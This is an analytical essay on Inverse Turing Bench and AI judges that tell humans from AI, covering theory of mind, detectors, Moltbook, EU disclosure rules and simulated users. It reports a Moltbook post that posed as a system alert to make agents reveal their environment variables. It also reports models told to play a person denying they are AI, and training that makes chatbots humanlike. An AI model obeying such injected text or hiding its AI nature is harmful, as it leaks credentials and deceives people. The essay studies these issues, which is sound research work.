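Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of judges that model minds would reach Opus's score, and 40% of judges that don't would also reach it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so if we started at even odds that Opus models minds, its score would raise the probability to only 56%. If only 5% of judges that don't model minds would reach that score, the probability would rise to 91%.

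The GPTZero and DistilBERT results suggest that the second percentage is not small. However, both detectors learned from labelled texts, while Opus got no labelled examples for this task. DetectGPT, which also needs no labels, did no better than guessing. This is probably the defender's best point, but it deserves only modest weight, because a general language model has been trained on a lot of AI writing and people's complaints about it, which could substitute for labels.

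### The reply from ELIZA

GPTZero did badly on ELIZA, while Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised it in every pair. Hager and colleagues infer that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. A defender can go further and argue that Opus has a wider idea of what a machine is, which includes even a 1960s program.

But ELIZA is easy to recognize as a machine. As Block explains, it searches each message for keywords and answers with a stock phrase. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may reply with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no keyword, it may return to an earlier remark that has nothing to do with the current one. A judge can notice this by checking whether the replies fit the questions, without any idea of what a machine knows or wants.

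GPT-4 also recognised ELIZA every time in 2024, but more capable AI witnesses easily fooled it. So a judge can identify ELIZA perfectly and still have a very poor understanding of how modern AI systems behave.

A fairer test would separate incoherence from being a machine by including some human witnesses who dodge every question for fun and some coherent programs that are not language models, such as one that picks suitable replies from a set written by people. If Opus classified the evasive humans as machines, we could learn little about its idea of a machine from its success with ELIZA. For now, the ELIZA pairs are good evidence that Opus and GPT-5.5 respond to something GPTZero misses, probably whether a conversation makes sense.

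### From 557 pairs to conversation in general

The benchmark measures how well a judge picks the human in its 557 pairs, but it is doubtful whether the scores apply to human and AI conversation in general.

The best judges may score well partly because they are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on their output. The results from Yuan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect, because their models judged texts from several generations of models. Models from 2026 were right 95.1% of the time about texts by the previous generation and 91.5% of the time about texts by their own.

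Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, looked at the same problem with newer judges. The judges' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended than on older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5 also recognised which company's model had written a text when that model was released after Opus 5.5. So a judge doesn't need to have seen a particular model's output to recognise its writing, at least in essays and stories of a few hundred words. This may not hold for five-word chat messages.

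Exposure to AI writing is harder to exclude. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. People also learn what AI is like by encountering it, so learning from this text is not cheating. But such exposure makes recognition a simpler explanation for a high score than reasoning. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written anonymous conference reviews, it named the right person for 76% of the reviews by people it said it knew very well, and for none by people it said it didn't know. This looks much more like remembering how someone writes than working out what they think.

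The disguised witnesses also all play the same laconic student. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) suggests what might happen with other characters. One detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.976 on text from five language models it wasn't trained on, when the kind of text stayed the same. When the kind of text changed, another detector fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop and finds that simple changes of style also make detectors less reliable. General language models may be more flexible than these detectors, but the benchmark can't show whether they are, because it uses only one persona.

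Finally, the transcripts still include the interrogators' reactions. A suspicious interrogator may test the witness or accuse it of being a bot, and a judge could adopt that suspicion despite the instruction to ignore the interrogator. This can't explain the high scores by itself, because a judge that followed the interrogators perfectly would be right in 69% of pairs without a persona prompt and 40% of pairs with one, well below Opus in both groups. But following the interrogators could raise a judge's score in one group and lower it in the other, which would exaggerate the effect of the persona prompt. Researchers could check for this by replacing the interrogator's comments with neutral versions of the same questions.

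### Accuracy or likeness to people

Even with perfect transcripts, it would be disputed whether a good verdict is one that is correct or one that matches what people would say. Watt wanted the machine to attribute minds where people do. On the pairs with a persona prompt, people mostly chose the AI as the human, so a judge that shared their idea of a human should also score about 40%. Opus scored 59%, so it detected the AI more often than people did, but it may have modelled their judgement less well.

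The two standards would rank judges very differently:

| Judge | Picks the human | Agrees with the interrogators |
|---|---|---|
| A flawless detector | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | Between 34% and 77% |
| A copy of the interrogators | 55% | 100% |
| A coin | 50% | 50% |

A flawless detector would agree with people only when they were right, so its rate of agreement would be little better than chance. The range for Opus's agreement with people is wide because Hager and colleagues report totals, not verdicts on single pairs. With the persona prompt, the interrogators were right in 108 of 271 pairs and Opus in 160. If Opus was right in all of those 108, the two agreed on 219 pairs, including 111 that both got wrong. If they were never right about the same pair, they agreed only on the three that both got wrong.

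There is some evidence that people and programs find different texts difficult. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* found only a weak correlation between the accuracy of detection systems and that of human participants, and it was not statistically significant.

According to Hager and colleagues, Watt thought that a judge that outperforms people might have a different kind of intelligence that is better at telling minds apart. That is possible, but GPTZero also outperforms people, and a more ordinary explanation is that the judge works like a trained detector.

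High agreement would not settle the question either, since a program could learn to predict people's verdicts without understanding them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between matching people's conclusions and matching how they reach them. It gives the example of an imagined engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on its forehead touches the dot, showing that it recognises itself. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, though the test may still be a good one for children.

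Comparing the cues that people and models rely on would show more directly how they judge. Researchers could take the alignment measure that Zhao and colleagues used and apply it to the weights that people and a model give each cue. In that experiment, GPT-5 relied much more than people did on punctuation and typos, so it reached its high accuracy by judging less like a person.

Each claim about a judge therefore needs its own score:

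| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| It can tell which witness is human | Accuracy, reported separately for each kind of witness |
| It sees minds where people do | Agreement with several human readers on each pair, including pairs they get wrong |
| It relies on the same evidence as people | Likeness of cue weights |
| It reasons about mental states | Change in its verdicts when a witness's motives change |

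The benchmark reports accuracy, which can support only the claim at the top. Testing the claim about theory of mind, at the bottom, requires a different experiment.

### A stronger test

No single change to the benchmark would be enough, because each one excludes a different way of doing well without theory of mind.

| Change | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Rewrite both witnesses in one style | Reliance on typing habits and tone |
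| Use unseen kinds of witness | Memory of particular systems or of one persona |
| Change a motive but not the style | Reliance on patterns in the text alone |
| Have the judge predict the next reply | Spotting cues without any expectations of each speaker |
| Let the judge ask the questions | Dependence on what an interrogator happened to ask |
| Compare with other theory-of-mind tests | A skill that has nothing to do with theory of mind |

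A third model could rewrite both witnesses' messages in the same plain style while keeping their content. However, *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that many paraphrasing methods change the surface of a text but leave its underlying style intact. Researchers would have to run a detector on the rewritten transcripts and discard the method if the detector could still identify the AI.

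Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, removed style more drastically. They reduced about a million web documents to outlines and then paraphrased the outlines. Each outline lists what each part of a text does and briefly describes its content. A classifier trained on the paraphrased outlines still identified 91.1% of AI documents across 19 evaluation datasets, while wrongly flagging 0.6% of human ones. The outlines used for testing had not been paraphrased, so a little of the original wording may have helped.

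To separate ideas from wording, Rajendhran and colleagues also had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram, a commercial detector that analyses wording, flagged 8%. Desai and colleagues later gave such stories to general language models. Fable 5.2 detected the AI's ideas in 98% of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%, although the two were about equally accurate at identifying who had written the words.

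A shared style would therefore make the test more informative, since it would expose differences between judges that ordinary detection hides. But statistical detection would still be possible, because what people and AI systems choose to say also has patterns that a classifier can learn. In one of the stories, Fable 5.2 based its verdict on stock choices and a stated moral, which a judge can notice without thinking about the author's mind.

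The unseen witnesses should include models released after the judge, characters other than the student, and different groups of people. New models alone would not be enough, because the detectors in *Detecting the Machine* performed much better on a new model than on a new kind of text.

Suppose an interrogator asks why the witness signed up, and the witness writes "bored and need the money tbh". Changing this to "bored and like being useful tbh" keeps the style but gives a motive that suits an AI assistant better than a paid participant. Changing it to "tired and need the money tbh" replaces a word but keeps the motive. If the first change lowers the judge's probability that the witness is human by 20 points and the second lowers it by 3, the motive accounts for about 17 points.

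The word "useful" might remind a judge of chatbots, though. A cleaner version would keep the transcript the same and change what the judge is told about the participants. In one condition, the judge is told that the human earned a bonus for seeming human, and in the other, for seeming like a machine. A stiff, formal reply should be much weaker evidence of an AI in the second condition. A detector that reads only the transcript must give the same score in both conditions, so any sensible change in the verdict has to come from reasoning about what the human was trying to do. Researchers would need to run real games with both kinds of bonus to know which verdicts are correct.

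Hu and colleagues warn that a model can also fail a harder test for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as a long text or an unfamiliar situation. A control question about what the human was paid for would catch some of these failures. They also describe BigToM, a set of stories for testing language models that varies what a character wants, believes or has observed, and checks whether the predicted action changes accordingly. Applying this method to the witnesses in a Turing test would most directly test the claim about theory of mind.

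In the benchmark's sample pair, the interrogator opens both conversations with the same question. A judge could see only such a question and estimate how likely various replies would be from a human and from an AI posing as one. The judge would need expectations about both speakers before seeing any cues in their answers.

A high score doesn't require theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention Maia, a chess program trained on human games, which correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without representing the player's mind. A model can also imitate people well from memory. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only a username and a forum. From these imitations, Opus recognised the intended user for 45% of the accounts it knew well and had already identified from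 real comments, but for none of the 149 accounts it neither knew nor had identified.

A test could use moves in a game instead of sentences, which would remove wording. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how people and language models play repeated games. In a test based on such games, a judge could try to predict the next move of each.

A judge that understands both kinds of speaker should be able to choose questions that separate them. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tests something close to this. One model questions another for as long as it chooses, then decides whether the other is the same model as itself or a different one instructed to imitate it. No humans take part, but the same procedure would work with them. It also tests whether the judge can act on what it infers, which Riemer and colleagues found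 to be a separate ability from prediction. A judge could still succeed with a memorised list of tricks, so other judges should read the same transcripts to show how much of its success came from the questions and how much from interpreting the answers.

### Comparison with other tests

Psychologists usually check a new test by comparing it with existing ones. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, two measures of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with measures of other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also calls for an account of how theory of mind relates to other abilities, which these correlations can support or contradict.

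The second half of this requirement is the harder one for language models to meet, because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Desai and colleagues found that, across 61 models, accuracy at detecting AI prose and ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with an index of general capability. A high correlation between detection and theory-of-mind scores would therefore be unsurprising even if the two abilities had nothing specific in common.

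A partial correlation removes the part that general capability explains. If *d* is detection, *t* a theory-of-mind test and *g* general capability, then

r(d,t without g) = [r(d,t) − r(d,g) × r(t,g)] ÷ √[(1 − r(d,g)²) × (1 − r(t,g)²)]

Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between detection and general capability, r(d,g). If a theory-of-mind test correlated at 0.90 with general capability and at 0.88 with detection, its partial correlation with detection, controlling for general capability, would be only 0.23.

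Researchers should also remove whatever a statistical detector can explain. For each judge, they could fit

log odds of answering "A" = a + b × (detector's score for A − score for B) + c × s

where *s* is 1 if the human is in A and −1 if the human is in B. A judge that relies on the same evidence as the detector gets a large *b* and a *c* near zero. A large *c* means that its verdicts follow the truth in ways the detector doesn't explain. This could still come from stylistic cues that the detector misses, so it would be wise to include Zhao and colleagues' 12 features as well. If models with a higher *c* also did better on theory-of-mind tests, after allowing for general capability, that would be real evidence for the benchmark.

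*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), the closest comparison so far, tested how well 187 people could tell human from AI texts. People who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were clearly better at it, but cognitive empathy, the part of empathy closest to theory of mind, made no detectable difference. This result doesn't support treating a high score as a sign of theory of mind. However, the texts came from blogs and social media, and empathy scores are not the same as performance on a theory-of-mind test. Repeating the study with conversations and theory-of-mind tasks such as the Strange Stories would show whether picking the human draws on theory of mind even in people.

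## What the measure is useful for

Inverse Turing Bench can be useful even if a high score isn't evidence of theory of mind, partly because it tests something that story tests leave out. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of Strachan and colleagues' tests, but when it judged transcripts in 2024, it correctly classified only 36% of the witnesses. A model can evidently follow a character's beliefs and still have a poor grasp of how people and chatbots behave.

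The material also differs in that nobody wrote the conversations to fit an answer. The answers are more certain than in most tests based on dialogue, because Jones and Bergen ran the games and know which witnesses were human. In those other tests, annotators can only agree on what a speaker probably felt.

Many practical uses don't depend on how a judge reaches its verdict. Someone who wants to keep bots out of a forum can use a judge that counts full stops, as long as its verdicts are accurate.

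### Agents among people and other agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or answering email, increasingly deal with other agents as well as people. Hager and colleagues argue that agents need to tell people from other agents to work well with both, and eventually to protect themselves from hostile agents.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, illustrates the problem. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 44,411 posts from the network's first days and used GPT-5.2 to label them. The model classed 73% as safe, 6.7% as manipulative and 1.4% as malicious. One malicious post imitated a system alert and told agents to reply with their environment variables, settings that often contain passwords. Whoever wrote it had thought about how an agent differs from a human reader, who would probably have ignored the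 post.

The agent here needed to recognise what the author was trying to do. Knowing whether the author was a person or another agent would not have helped much, because an agent shouldn't give its passwords to either.

Telling humans from AI matters more to anyone who wants to know what the agents on Moltbook did by themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be posing as AI on the site. The benchmark doesn't cover this reversal of the usual Turing test, because none of its witnesses are humans posing as AI.

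Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from independent activity by looking at when accounts posted. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person may tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each account:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

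An account with gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, 1 hour, 12 hours and 2.5 hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1. Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of independent activity and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1, and the rest were unclear.

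The site went offline for 44 hours after a security failure, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, but it mainly shows that these accounts had attentive owners. An agent could also post irregularly because of technical faults or because few posts led it to reply.

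Even perfect timing data would not show who wrote the words. If a person tells an agent to announce a new religion, an AI writes the text for a human's idea. A judge trained to choose between human and AI has no good answer for such a post, and Inverse Turing Bench doesn't test such posts.

### Knowing when a partner is a machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that the systems tell them they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. The rule has exceptions for cases where this is obvious and for some systems used against crime. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

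The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but did not postpone this duty. It did defer some duties to mark AI-generated content, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, by the law firm Paul Weiss. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and a requirement that watermark detection be interoperable takes effect on 2 February 2027.

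The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. A notice in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will meet people, the agent should identify itself wherever this is reasonably likely. An agent that could reliably recognise people might disclose only to them, but identifying itself to everyone is simpler and safer.

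The exception for obvious cases depends on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful member of the likely audience. A provider using an AI judge to estimate this would need one that makes the same mistakes as people, as Watt wanted. A more accurate judge could make a chatbot seem obviously artificial even though most users would take it for a person.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models admit to being AI when asked directly. Six models each answered 20 versions of the question in text, under 35 sets of instructions, with ten repetitions of each combination, which makes 7,000 tests per model. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose.

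As plain assistants, most of the models said they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often. Simple instructions such as "You are a female called Jane who is 20 years old" reduced disclosure to below 50% in most of them. When also told never to say they were AI, all six disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of tests. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to these instructions still left disclosure below 25%.

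These tests used single questions in English, on GPT-4o and other models that newer systems have since overtaken, so current rates may differ. However well a model is trained, disclosure on request also helps only people who ask, and someone who receives a call in a relative's cloned voice may never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and see disclosure as one safeguard among several.

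A judge could also alert people that they may be talking to an AI before they suspect it themselves. But the AI systems least likely to disclose what they are are the ones told to play a human, and those instructions also reduce the best language models' accuracy as judges on the benchmark to just under 60%. GPTZero looks more promising for this purpose.

Sometimes people need to know who a partner is, not only whether the partner is human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily be chance. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend imitating the same person. A judge that only tells human from AI could identify the system in those rounds, but it would label the friend human without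 detecting the impersonation.

### Checking simulated users

Developers often test AI products on simulated users, which are language models that play the customer. These tests are informative only if the simulated users behave like real customers, and a Turing test is one way to check this.

*SWE-Together* (2026) used this measure to test simulated users of coding agents. Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes 50%, so the annotators may have been guessing.

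But annotators may miss real differences, as Zhao and colleagues' work on encoding and readout showed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) reports that SWE-Together's simulated users tended to give passive replies throughout a session. It used GPT-6 Luna as the judge and measured realism like this:

Turing distance = |p − 50|

The distance is |p − 50|, where p is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge identifies the real user. For one simulator, the distance was 19.3 for single replies and 24.7 for whole sessions, so the judge picked up more of a difference in longer material. A distance of 19.3 means that the judge was right either 69.3% or 30.7% of the time, and in both cases it responded to a real difference. The judge also saw each pair in both orders, a check that Hager and colleagues do not report.

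A distance of zero is a good result only if the judge can notice differences. Researchers can test this first on messages whose source they know. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini rated 998 real messages and AI reconstructions of them for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94.

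Simulated users can sound human and still mislead a developer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulated users gave more uniformly positive feedback. A developer who relied on them could overestimate a product. More capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators, so choosing the strongest model isn't enough to solve the problem.

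### Training models to seem human

A measure of realism can also become a training target. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators that receive a reward when a judge finds their replies human. In a separate evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them more humanlike than simulators trained to produce replies similar to the real ones. After such training, the training judge's approval is weaker evidence of realism, because the simulator may have learned what that judge overlooks, so researchers need a different judge or people. The study also recruited 360 human participants.

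Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, did something similar with the 557 games in Inverse Turing Bench. They asked language models to pick the human in each pair and explain their choice, then grouped the explanations of the most accurate model, GPT-5, into 32 traits. A model rated every conversation on these traits, and a logistic regression combined the ratings into a single score for human-likeness. A version with 16 traits correctly classified 77% of individual witnesses.

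The weights don't describe human conversation in general. For example, natural use of slang counted slightly against a witness being human once the other traits were taken into account, as expected given the persona prompt. Still, the score also separated people from GPT-3.5 in medical conversations, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

Hasan and colleagues then had several models generate conversations, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They tested one of the trained models by having 69 people play doctors and chat with pairs of chatbots posing as patients. The trained model had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the original version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Each model took part in only a little over 200 comparisons, so the eight-point improvement over the original is suggestive but not conclusive. Participants also compared chatbots only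 with other chatbots, so the test doesn't show that the trained model could pass for a person.

More humanlike models have good uses, such as letting medical students practise difficult conversations. Hasan and colleagues warn that people could also use the method to deceive and impersonate others, and that there is no direct way to prevent deliberate misuse.

Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed error analysis because they want the benchmark to keep measuring a general ability rather than become a target for tuning.

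The decision offers limited protection. Masum Hasan is a co-author of both papers, and HAL's traits, weights and training code are public, so anyone who wants a humanlike model can start with those. However, a list of the cues that mislead judges would probably help an impersonator more than a list of traits that mark people as human, so there is still a case for withholding it. Withholding it also prevents other researchers from checking the analysis.

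### When a judge is wrong about a person

A forum moderator usually has to assess one account, not pick the human from a pair, so the relevant figure is GPTZero's 77.4% accuracy on individual witnesses. Hager and colleagues do not say how its errors were divided between humans and AIs. If it were equally accurate on both, it would flag 77.4% of AI accounts and wrongly flag 22.6% of people.

The chance that a flagged account really is an AI also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of all accounts that are AI:

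P(AI | flagged) = 0.774b ÷ [0.774b + 0.226(1 − b)]

The table applies this to a forum with 1,000 accounts.

| AI accounts | AIs flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 224 | 3% |
| 50 (5%) | 39 | 215 | 15% |
| 200 (20%) | 155 | 181 | 46% |
| 500 (50%) | 387 | 113 | 77% |

If 5% of 1,000 accounts are AI, a moderator who bans every flagged account removes 215 people and 39 AIs, and misses 11 AIs. The detector would have to flag only about one person in 220, while still catching as many AIs, for people to make up no more than a tenth of the flagged accounts. A stricter threshold would spare more people but miss more AIs.

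Judging several conversations from the same account may help only a little, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. The detector will probably keep flagging someone whose ordinary writing looks like a chatbot's, and the moderator would grow more confident in the same mistake. If the errors were independent, each flag would multiply the odds that the account is an AI by 3.4 (0.774 ÷ 0.226), so three flags would raise the probability from 5% to 68%.

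The right response to a flag depends on how bad each kind of error is. If banning a person is four times as bad as leaving an AI alone, a ban is justified only when the probability that the flagged account is an AI is above 80%, since 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. A single flag does not raise the probability that high in any of the forums in the table.

Asking an account holder to confirm that they are human does much less harm than wrongly banning them. If bothering a person this way is a tenth as bad as missing an AI, and the check reliably settles the matter, it is worthwhile when the probability that the account is an AI is above about 9%. If 5% of accounts are AIs, a flag is enough to justify the check but nowhere near enough for a ban. The check would have to be more than asking "Are you an AI?", because a model instructed to play a person often won't admit it.
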